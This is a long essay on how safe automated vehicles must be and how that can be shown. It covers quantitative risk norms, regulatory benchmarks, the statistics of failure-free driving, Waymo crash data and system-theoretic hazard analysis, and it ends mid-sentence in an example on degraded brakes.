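A figure of 49 serious injuries per billion hours is useful for a release decision only if someone has decided how many are acceptable. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose making that decision first. Their norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from frightening a pedestrian to killing one. Designers then divide all possible incidents into types and give each type a share of these limits. In one of the paper's illustrations, 70% of slow collisions with pedestrians or cyclists cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If designers allow ten such collisions per billion hours, seven count towards the limit for light injuries and three towards the limit for moderate ones. The total for each class, across all incident types, must be below its limit.

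Warg and colleagues prefer this to rating hazards in separate traffic situations, because an automated vehicle's behaviour partly determines which situations it meets. They consider a fault that reduces a car's maximum braking to 4 m/s². This is dangerous for a human driver who expects stronger braking, but an automated vehicle that detects the fault can drive more slowly and keep larger gaps. How often it needs to brake harder than 4 m/s² therefore depends on its driving style. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes the same point about the scenario sum. The frequencies in the table above depend partly on the vehicle's behaviour, so engineers have to estimate them again if that behaviour changes.

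The norm also deals with part of the problem of unlisted scenarios. Its incident types cover every conceivable incident by definition, so a collision on ice counts against the limit for collisions even if nobody thought of ice. But the engineers still have to analyse the scenarios to show that such collisions are rare enough. Warg and colleagues accept this, but make the analysis part of the design work rather than the safety goals. They do not say how safe is safe enough.

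*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) bases limits of this kind on Swedish records of pedestrian injuries, with separate limits for different impact speeds. The allowed probability of hitting someone in one encounter is the average time between encounters with pedestrians divided by the required average time between accidents. For example, if a vehicle encounters a pedestrian once every 10 hours on average and is allowed an average of one accident every 10 million hours, it may hit the pedestrian in at most one encounter in a million. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues propose that the vehicle check whether it meets the norm as it drives, taking account of its capability and the conditions around it.

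Werling and colleagues describe a framework that BMW applied to an actual product, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The framework requires

k × (injury rate of the system) < (injury rate of human drivers),

where k is a safety factor greater than 1. The condition applies separately to all injuries, to injuries that are severe or fatal, and to deaths. In their illustration, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. With a safety factor of 2, which is an invented value, the system would have to cause fewer than 75 severe or fatal injuries in the same time.

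To meet the target, the engineers first work out how often each dangerous behaviour may happen and set integrity levels with the ISO 26262 scheme. They then develop the hardware and software by that standard's usual processes. These processes remain the protection against programming errors because there is no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. The calculation instead covers known imperfections, such as a sensor that occasionally misses a pedestrian. The engineers estimate the resulting injuries by running computer simulations with randomly drawn scenarios and sensor errors.

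Breaking a system into parts reduces the amount of data needed to estimate how often it fails. In one example, a vehicle brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. If their errors are independent, the estimated probability that the vehicle fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000. Testing only the complete vehicle would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

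The numbers can also guide a redesign. In another example, vehicles cut in from a congested lane, and the risk from this scenario alone exceeds the limit for the whole system. The simulation shows that the automated car's speed is the main cause. A lower top speed would make the system much less useful, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane.

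Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list of scenarios, so BMW monitors the cars after their release. They also find a mismatch between their target and ISO 26262. As *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes, the standard does not state the acceptable risk behind its integrity levels. Werling and colleagues infer a limit of about 10⁻⁸ per hour for hardware at the highest level. This limit applies to each hazard separately, however many there are. A hundred hazards at that limit would add up to about 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a comparison with human drivers depends on the total.

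### Checking the claim from outside

Road authorities have to assess other people's estimates. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, the authorities want an assessment that is fair and that they can explain to politicians and the public. The two researchers propose residual risk as an important measure because they consider the concept widely understood. That seems optimistic, since Nolte and colleagues observe that engineers use "safe" to mean that the risk is tolerable, while dictionaries and much of the public use it to mean that there is no risk.

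Op den Camp and de Gelder's method uses databases of scenarios recorded in ordinary traffic, which show how often each scenario occurs. Simulations supply the crash probabilities and consequences, and tests on tracks and roads show whether the simulations are realistic. The number of possible scenarios is virtually infinite, so the method depends on many organisations sharing their databases. The method does not include an acceptance limit.

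He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, aim for a proof instead of an estimate. Let f(x) be 1 if scenario x ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. A deterministic proof of safety would have to show that f(x) = 0 in every scenario, which they consider impractical for a robot or vehicle with complex AI in a complex environment. Simulation is easier but can understate the risk, because the simulated world differs from the real one. They propose proving that

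E[f(x)] < θ,

where E[f(x)] is the average of f over the scenarios that the machine meets, or in other words its failure rate, and θ is a limit that engineers lower as the machine improves.

This is a programme for future research, and they do not prove such a limit for any vehicle. Their examples of θ include 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. For automated vehicles they suggest a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half of survey respondents found acceptable. It is doubtful whether a limit with that level of support could justify release. The simple version of f also counts a scrape and a fatal crash equally, although their formula allows other ways of scoring failures.

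### Positive risk balance in regulation

BMW's target is a form of positive risk balance, the requirement that an automated vehicle cause less harm overall than comparable human driving. A vehicle that drives only on easy roads will have fewer crashes, but so will the human drivers it is compared with. Werling and colleagues therefore note that restricting a system to safer conditions can also make its target stricter.

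Regulators make a similar comparison, but with a better driver than average. Nolte and colleagues examined UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that still need a driver ready to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles. Both define a risk as unreasonable if the overall level of risk is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", although neither defines risk itself. The UN regulation also refers to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which implies that some other collisions will still occur.

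Whether an automated vehicle is judged safe enough can depend on which human driver it is compared with. Suppose that human drivers on average cause 150 serious injuries per billion hours, that competent and careful drivers cause 60, and that an automated vehicle causes 100. The vehicle has a positive risk balance against the average driver, but its risk is unreasonable by the UN and EU definition. There is no agreed figure for competent and careful drivers. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe an attempt to define competent driving from the opinions of expert assessors, but so far it covers only the distance that drivers keep on motorways.

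In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical rules under two international agreements, and that a UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead says they take effect about a month after the vote.

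The rules do not set a simple numerical test. At a session in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that in May 2026 the engineering association SAE proposed guidance that would treat performance problems as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of their frequency and severity. If adopted, the guidance would bring the test closer to a probabilistic one.

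Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second. If cheap automated taxis drew many passengers away from trains, traffic and total injuries could rise even though each taxi was as safe as a careful driver.

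### Objections to numerical targets

An average can hide a group that becomes worse off. In this invented example, automated driving reduces serious injuries by a third overall but increases those to pedestrians by 40%:

| Serious injuries per billion hours | Human driving | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 100 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 150 | 100 |

Warg and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem. They argue that even if a vehicle caused few deaths in total, people would hardly accept a design that assigned all of those deaths to children because children were harder to avoid. Engineers can address this by setting a separate limit for each group. A limit of 50 for pedestrians would rule out the vehicle in the table.

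This limit would prevent the release of a vehicle that avoids 50 serious injuries per billion hours in total. Still, it seems reasonable to make the manufacturer fix the problem first, because pedestrians would otherwise bear more risk so that other people could travel more safely. Separate limits are practical for only a few groups, because accident data for small groups are sparse and the vehicle may be unable to recognise their members. Warg and colleagues give the example of pedestrians with haemophilia, whom no sensor could distinguish from anyone else.

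A numerical target can also permit harm that would be cheap to prevent. Suppose the limit is 150 serious injuries per billion hours of driving and a vehicle causes 100. Even if a €1 million software change would prevent 20 of these injuries over a billion hours, at €50,000 each, the target gives the manufacturer no reason to make the change. A safety factor does not solve this, because it only lowers the limit.

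The usual answer is to add a duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which requires the manufacturer to make further improvements unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Some improvements are so cheap and obviously useful that no calculation is needed, but in harder cases the manufacturer has to estimate how much harm a change would prevent. Staff at California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, warn in a paper on ALARP that attempts to balance safety against cost often turn into subjective arguments. A duty to go beyond the target therefore makes probabilities more useful.

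Choosing a human benchmark is a value judgement that accident statistics cannot settle. Regulators have to decide whether to compare the vehicle with all drivers, including drunk ones, or only with careful ones. Paté-Cornell responds to such problems by keeping the analysis of risk separate from the decision-maker's preferences. The separation helps but is incomplete, because values also affect what analysts count. Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Somebody has to decide whether that exclusion covers a collision in which the vehicle brakes sharply and a lorry hits it from behind.

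Warg and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem controversial to state how many people a vehicle may kill or injure per hour of operation. They reply that existing standards already permit such harm implicitly through their integrity levels. This argument does not show that any particular limit is acceptable, but a published number lets pedestrians see what risk others have accepted for them and argue for a lower one.

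## How well the probabilities can be known

A published limit on serious injuries protects pedestrians only if someone can show that the vehicle stays below it. The most direct evidence is a long stretch of driving without the injury or other failure that the limit covers.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a vehicle fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. Divide t hours of driving into n short intervals. The vehicle gets through each interval with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, so its chance of getting through all of them is

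(1 − λt/n)ⁿ,

which approaches exp(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. If λ = 3/t, this is exp(−3), or about 5%, and for any higher rate it is lower still. After t hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/t. One failure in the t hours raises the limit to 4.7/t, and two raise it to 6.3/t.

The 95% confidence level means that a vehicle with an unacceptable rate would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular vehicle is acceptable, which also depends on how likely the vehicle was to be acceptable before the test.

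To support a target of one failure in a billion hours, engineers need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. Running continuously, one machine would take about 340,000 years to reach that total, and 1,000 machines would take about 340 years.

Road deaths are more frequent than that. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, so a vehicle would have to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Safer vehicles can also fail this test. One with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance.

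The same formula appears in ISO 21448, the standard for dangers that arise without any part failing. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain how the standard applies it to an emergency braking system. The system fails if it brakes needlessly even once before reaching the required distance. The engineers cannot then simply drive further, because every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. The standard's example uses a confidence level of about two-thirds, and 99% would require more than four times the distance.

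### The classic results

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the tiny failure rates required of aircraft software, because it would take far too long. They also considered running several separately written versions of a program and letting them vote to avoid this problem. This makes the calculated failure rate very small only if the versions fail independently, and testing that independence takes as long as testing the whole system.

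Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using degrees of belief. Suppose that engineers start with no preference between one failure rate and another. After t hours without a failure, their probability that the next s hours will also be free of failures is

t/(t + s).

If s equals t, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only an even chance that the next thousand will also be free of failure. Engineers who want to claim more need other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence has some value but doubted that it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

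Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the arithmetic for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and imagined a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour:

| What the test should show about deaths | Miles | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
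| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Rate 20% better than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |

They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. None of these results implies that the machines are dangerous. A fleet already in service can collect miles much faster than 100 test cars.

### What the driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's first figure. Those miles can support strong conclusions about common crashes but much weaker ones about deaths.

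The most useful outside analysis is Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and compares them with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read every Waymo crash narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes, including the doubtful ones. In this table, a rate of 1 means the same as human drivers:

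| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Relative rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | none given |

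The first three rows show a clear improvement. The fourth, which concerns the trade-off in emergency braking, suggests that Waymo's vehicles avoid hitting the car ahead without being hit from behind more often, although the interval barely includes no difference. The rows for pedestrians and cyclists are largely inconclusive because there were so few crashes that the results are consistent with either a large improvement or a serious deterioration.

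The zero in the last row is the easiest to misread. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A vehicle as dangerous as a human driver would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crash in 50 million miles. The 3/t rule gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

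Waymo's own figures cover more miles. By June 2026 its vehicles had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer with any injury. The 95% reduction corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the benchmark is right, the uncertainty in a count of 3 puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. The additional miles also settle some of the rows that were in doubt. Waymo counts 9 crashes that injured cyclists, against an expected 65, and 7 that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93.

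Crash counts for single cities can still be very small. The site lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two there over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

In March 2026 Waymo said it did not list fatal crashes separately because it still had too few miles for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. At the human rate in the institute's data, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's true rate were half as high, its fleet would average three. Waymo could show an improvement with 95% confidence only if the fleet had at most one fatal crash, and the chance of that would be about 20%.

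### What the intervals leave out

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the crash counts but not for differences between the two groups being compared, and there are several here. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data by speed limit, so they could not correct for this. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its vehicles drive, but not for the time of day.

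Empty vehicles also complicate injury comparisons, since about half of the Waymo vehicles in the institute's crashes had nobody on board. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect on severity across several companies. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless vehicles with passengers the share was 44%, so empty seats explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by 82%, the same as crashes with injuries. This is a good defence of its overall figures, but it does not show how badly a passenger would be hurt in a given crash.

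The companies supply the narratives. Jang, who used a language model to classify them, found that 7.5% of the crashes with a recorded injury looked too minor to report because the narrative never mentioned the injury. Omissions like this could make the institute's count too low. They would cancel the overall result only if they kept more than two-thirds of the reportable crashes out of the count, which seems very unlikely. If the reduction had been only 10% or 20%, omissions could have explained it.

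Waymo's injury benchmark also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. Insurance claims avoid some of the reporting problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a joint study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, they were 86% and 90% lower.

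Peer-reviewed work supports the same conclusion. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published an analysis of 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. However, company researchers wrote much of this literature, and even the outside analyses rely on Waymo's mileage. Most other operators publish no comparable mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. There is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles crash and injure people less often than human drivers on city streets, but it covers only one company.

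### Ways to need less testing

A developer has no such record when deciding whether to release a new vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the required driving distance, each of which replaces some driving with an assumption.

One approach is to count a more frequent event that can lead to the rare one. In an invented example, the limit for rear-end crashes caused by needless braking is one in 10 million miles, which takes 30 million miles without such a crash to show. If one needless braking in 50 leads to a crash, the limit for needless braking is once in 200,000 miles, which takes only 600,000 miles without needless braking to show. This reduction depends entirely on the figure of one in 50. Analysts usually treat that figure as exact, though it may come from an older system that braked more gently or drove in lighter traffic.

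Engineers can also divide a failure into steps. In false braking, the system predicts a collision that is not going to happen and then decides to act on the prediction. False predictions are more common than false braking, so engineers can estimate their frequency sooner. They then multiply it by the share of false predictions that lead to braking. Both estimates are uncertain, but if each has 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95%. Engineers can estimate the share from earlier vehicles' recordings, but only if the old and new sensors make the same kinds of false prediction.

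Redundancy could reduce the amount of testing needed the most. In the earlier example with three sensors, 1,000 encounters with pedestrians were enough to estimate that the vehicle would fail to brake about once in 90,000 encounters, provided that the sensors' errors were independent. If low sun blinds all three sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate is at least nine times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such encounter.

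Other methods change the statistics. A sequential test lets engineers check the result after every event and continue after a failure, which helps when failures occur, but it seldom shortens a test without failures. For a vehicle to pass sooner than it would in the ordinary test at 99% confidence, engineers would have to accept a more than 92% chance of rejecting a vehicle that is as good as they hope.

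Crash rates can be estimated in simulation, without driving on roads. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated episodes with the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The estimated rate was 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. A rate that high is easy to measure, but at the human rate the same simulator would need about 2,000 times as much driving to produce the same number of crashes. He and colleagues call this difficulty the "curse of rarity", since most of the data contain almost no information about the events that matter. The simulation gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate leaves out sensor errors.

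Engineers can make dangerous situations more common in a simulator and correct for this afterwards. If pedestrians step out 1,000 times as often as they do in real traffic, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The correction is only as good as the engineers' knowledge of how often pedestrians really step out. Betschinske and colleagues suggest doing something similar with difficult routes on real roads, but they found no study that had calculated the saving.

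They concluded that every approach has gaps and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. This conclusion is more credible because the study was funded by Continental, a car parts supplier that would benefit from shorter tests.

### Starting from what the engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a vehicle before its road test, and Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge. They express their initial belief as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives the same 3/t limit as before. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that is also supposed to add no information, gives 1.9/t. With it, a developer would need 143 million miles without a death, instead of 224 million, to show that a vehicle matches the human death rate. The 81-million-mile reduction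 comes from the choice of prior, and Betschinske and colleagues rightly reject that as a justification for less testing.

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to remove this freedom. The engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds, among the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied it to road testing in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020).

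For a worked case with invented beliefs, let p be the human death rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles. The engineers have a confidence of θ, based on how they developed the vehicle, that its rate is no higher than ε = p/10. They claim nothing else. In the worst case, every good vehicle has a rate of exactly ε, which makes a clean record as unlikely as possible for a good vehicle. Every other vehicle has a rate just above p, which makes a clean record as likely as possible for a bad one. After t miles without a death, their confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

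θ exp(−εt) / [θ exp(−εt) + (1 − θ) exp(−pt)].

This reaches 95% after the following distances:

| Initial confidence θ | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 244 million |
| 80% | 129 million |
| 90% | 62 million |
| 95% | none |

Engineers whose initial confidence θ is 50% have to drive further than with the ordinary test, while those who start at 95% don't need to drive at all. The test distance therefore depends mostly on θ, and the engineers can't use a road test to find out what θ should have been. The method is useful because it makes this belief explicit, so a regulator can see it and ask for the reasons.

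A single death during the test can destroy the engineers' confidence that the rate is at most ε. In the worst case, all the vehicles that meet this limit are almost perfect, and such vehicles would hardly ever be involved in a death. The engineers can prevent this by also stating a lower limit. If they start from 90% confidence and assume that no real vehicle has less than a thousandth of the human death rate, they need about 570 million miles with one death, compared with 62 million with none. The ordinary test would need about 350 million.

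### When the record describes a different machine

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, which is often reasonable for a worn seal. But the failure rate from a systematic fault depends on where the vehicle drives. Suppose a vehicle meets the freezing tight turns from the earlier brake software example once in 10 million miles in a warm city and once in 10,000 miles in a cold one. Moving the vehicle to the cold city raises its failure rate by a factor of 1,000, even though the software is the same. The company could hardly have predicted this rise from millions of failure-free miles in the warm city.

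Waymo's crash rates are good evidence about more driving of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about driving in a Chicago winter. About a third of its miles come from Phoenix. In the March 2026 version of its site, Waymo noted that none of its cities had significant snow and that its crash comparison covered only surface streets, because it still had few miles on motorways.

Insurers have long had to price risks with little history. They often use credibility weighting, which combines a customer's own record with the average of a wider group and relies more on the customer's record as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this method to vehicles that move into new conditions, though someone still has to judge how similar the old and new conditions are.

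Learned components make the problem worse. A neural network that recognises pedestrians gets its behaviour from training examples, so engineers cannot read its rules and list the situations in which it will fail. Retraining it to fix one kind of error may cause another in situations it used to handle well. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes in a system can shift its behaviour enough to make earlier data unrepresentative.

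Driverless fleets change their software often. CBT News, a trade site, reported that Waymo was expanding in 2026 despite "a string of recent recalls". Waymo's published comparisons combine all its software and hardware versions, because separate figures would rest on far fewer miles. If a company released a new version every 20 million miles and counted only the current version's miles, the 3/t limit would be 15 deaths per 100 million miles even with no deaths, about eleven times the human rate. The company can count the older miles only if it assumes the new version is at least as safe as the earlier ones. This is often plausible, because developers test each version before release and fix known errors, but the road record cannot prove it.

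A mistake in a shared update reaches the whole fleet at about the same time, so a spell of bad weather could cause many crashes within hours. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they are too narrow for this kind of event.

### How far expert teams differ

When there is no record, analysts build the total from fault trees, component data and judgement. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre helped organise several exercises to test whether different teams would get the same answer for the same plant. In one exercise, around 1990, eleven teams from different European countries analysed a facility that stored ammonia, a toxic gas, and their risk estimates differed widely.

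The ASSURANCE project repeated the experiment about ten years later, with seven experienced teams and another ammonia storage facility. Each team chose its own methods and data, so the exercise tested the whole process of analysis. The organisers compared the results stage by stage to find where they diverged. The teams agreed fairly well on which accidents would be the most severe, but their estimates of how often the same accident would happen sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Teams that ranked accidents by their consequences alone also chose quite different priorities from those that considered frequency.

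People who rate hazards in categories disagree in much the same way, so using numbers does not remove the disagreement. A safety factor of 2, like the invented one in the BMW example, offers little protection against differences this large.

Chemical plants are an imperfect comparison for vehicles. A large release of ammonia is so rare that no team can check its estimate of the probability against experience, whereas a fleet of vehicles soon has enough minor crashes to show that an estimate is bad. The comparison seems fair for deaths and for any vehicle that has not yet been on the road.

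### Whether uncertain totals are still useful

Rae, Alexander and McDermid concluded in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (2014) that there is too little evidence that quantitative risk assessment is fit for its purpose. They argued that blaming failures on badly done analyses, as defenders often do, helps only if people can tell a good analysis from a bad one before an accident happens. They collected the flaws described in the literature and in peer reviews of real assessments, and arranged them into a maturity scale that reviewers can use to check an analysis. Avoiding every known flaw makes an analysis easier to trust but does not show that the total risk it calculates is accurate.

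Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, defended the method in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He argued that decisions should be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", meaning that the numbers should be one input alongside traditional safety requirements, such as backup systems and safety margins. He also argued that independent experts should review the numbers. In his view, the main benefit is what engineers learn about the plant, including which combinations of failures they had overlooked and which parts contribute most to the risk. An analysis can therefore be useful even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong.

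The defence works best when the errors are shared. If a team overestimates the brake valve failure rate by a factor of 100 in two designs with similar valves, both totals are wrong but the comparison may be right. The defence is weaker when the options depend on different data. In the earlier example with three driving scenarios, the pedestrian scenario caused 40 serious injuries per billion hours and the next largest caused 5. The pedestrian scenario still ranks first as long as its estimate is less than eight times too high relative to the other. Errors as large as the differences in ASSURANCE could easily reverse that order.

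Apostolakis's argument is therefore stronger when engineers are looking for weaknesses in a design, and Rae and colleagues' is stronger when a company uses the total to show that it meets a limit. Claiming a positive risk balance is like showing that a limit is met, because it compares a calculated rate for a new machine with a measured rate for human drivers, and the two rates have few errors in common.

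Vehicle makers can check their predictions against experience in a way that reactor designers cannot. Before releasing a vehicle, a company could publish the rate it expects for each type of crash, including minor ones, and let outsiders compare these predictions with the results of the first 10 or 20 million miles. If minor crashes were five times as frequent as predicted, nobody should rely on the same model's figure for deaths.

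## Safety arguments that do without probabilities

If nobody can trust a calculated figure for deaths, engineers may do better to argue for safety without one. They can search a design for ways it could become dangerous and rule each one out. They can also give the vehicle fixed driving rules, or build in more protection than the calculations call for. Defenders of these approaches don't all reject probabilities, but they think many serious dangers can't be usefully quantified.

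### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes an influential case of this kind in the handbook for her own method (Leveson and Thomas (2018), *STPA Handbook*). The argument starts from accidents in which every part worked as specified. The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to switch off its engines once sensors in its legs registered the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals, which was expected but missing from the software requirements. The software engineers had started the program early to spread the load on the processor, so it registered a landing when the legs unfolded and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

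An aircraft ran off the end of a very wet runway for a similar reason. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, until signals such as spinning wheels indicated that it had landed. The wheels slid over the water, so the reversers stayed blocked. In a less serious case, a hire company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, so it disabled all the cars that were carried on a ferry.

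Engineers who added up the failure rates of the parts would have missed all these problems, because no part failed. Slides published by INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, therefore distinguish safety from reliability. A vehicle that often fails to start is unreliable but doesn't hurt anyone. Leveson argues that analysing parts separately works only if they behave the same alone as together and have no feedback loops between them, which is seldom true of machines that rely heavily on software.

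Leveson's next premise is that design errors have no meaningful failure rate. Engineers can assign a probability to an event only if they treat it as random, and she holds that software and people do not fit that assumption. This seems too strong, because the conditions that trigger a design error, such as a wet runway, do have a frequency. But engineers can use that frequency only after somebody has found the error, which is the purpose of the analysis, so the premise is close enough to the truth at the design stage.

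She concludes that a numerical analysis leaves out what matters most. Whether she is right depends on what share of accidents happen without a failed part. The handbook gives striking examples and mentions "hundreds of others", but it doesn't give the share. Her conclusion also holds only for totals calculated from the failure rates of parts, so it doesn't apply to Waymo's crash counts, which cover crashes from every cause, including design errors.

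In one of her examples, a manufacturer wrongly predicted that an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Even 1,000 aircraft flying without a break would log only 336,000 hours in two weeks, so the chance of two such events at the predicted rate would be about 1 in 1,800. The malfunction also cut power to the system that should have removed the smoke. A fault tree can reveal a shared power supply, as it did for the two brake circuits, so this example is stronger evidence against careless probability estimates than against the older methods.

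### System-theoretic process analysis of the weak brakes

Leveson's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a problem of controlling the machine so that it stays within limits, and accidents as the result of inadequate control. The analysis has four steps, applied here to an invented case in which a driverless vehicle with degraded brakes approaches a pedestrian crossing.

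The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, here death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than most engineers do, to mean a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Degraded brakes are therefore a possible cause of the hazard, which is that the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from people and obstacles. Reversing this hazard gives a first, very general constraint that the vehicle must keep a safe distance.

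The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A remote operator supervises the driving computer, which sends braking commands to the brake unit that operates the brakes. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Each controller also has a process model, its internal representation of what it controls. The driving computer's model includes how hard the vehicle can brake.

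In the third step the team asks how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, which they describe as provably complete:

| Way of being unsafe | Example for the command "brake" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not brake when a pedestrian is on the crossing |
| Given | The computer brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The computer brakes too late for the vehicle to stop before the crossing |
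| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer releases the brakes before the pedestrian has crossed |

Every entry has to state the circumstances, since no engineer would include a command that was always unsafe.

Finally the team looks for scenarios that explain each entry. Take braking too late. Suppose that the computer's process model has the vehicle braking at 6 m/s², and that the brake unit reports only complete failures, as its specification requires. The brakes have weakened to 3 m/s², but they have not failed, so the computer receives no report. At 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, it starts braking 16 metres before the crossing, although it now needs 33. The vehicle enters the crossing at about 36 km/h. The brakes are worn, but the computer and the brake unit both did what their designers specified. The missing feedback is a design error, and the team can turn it into a concrete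 constraint:

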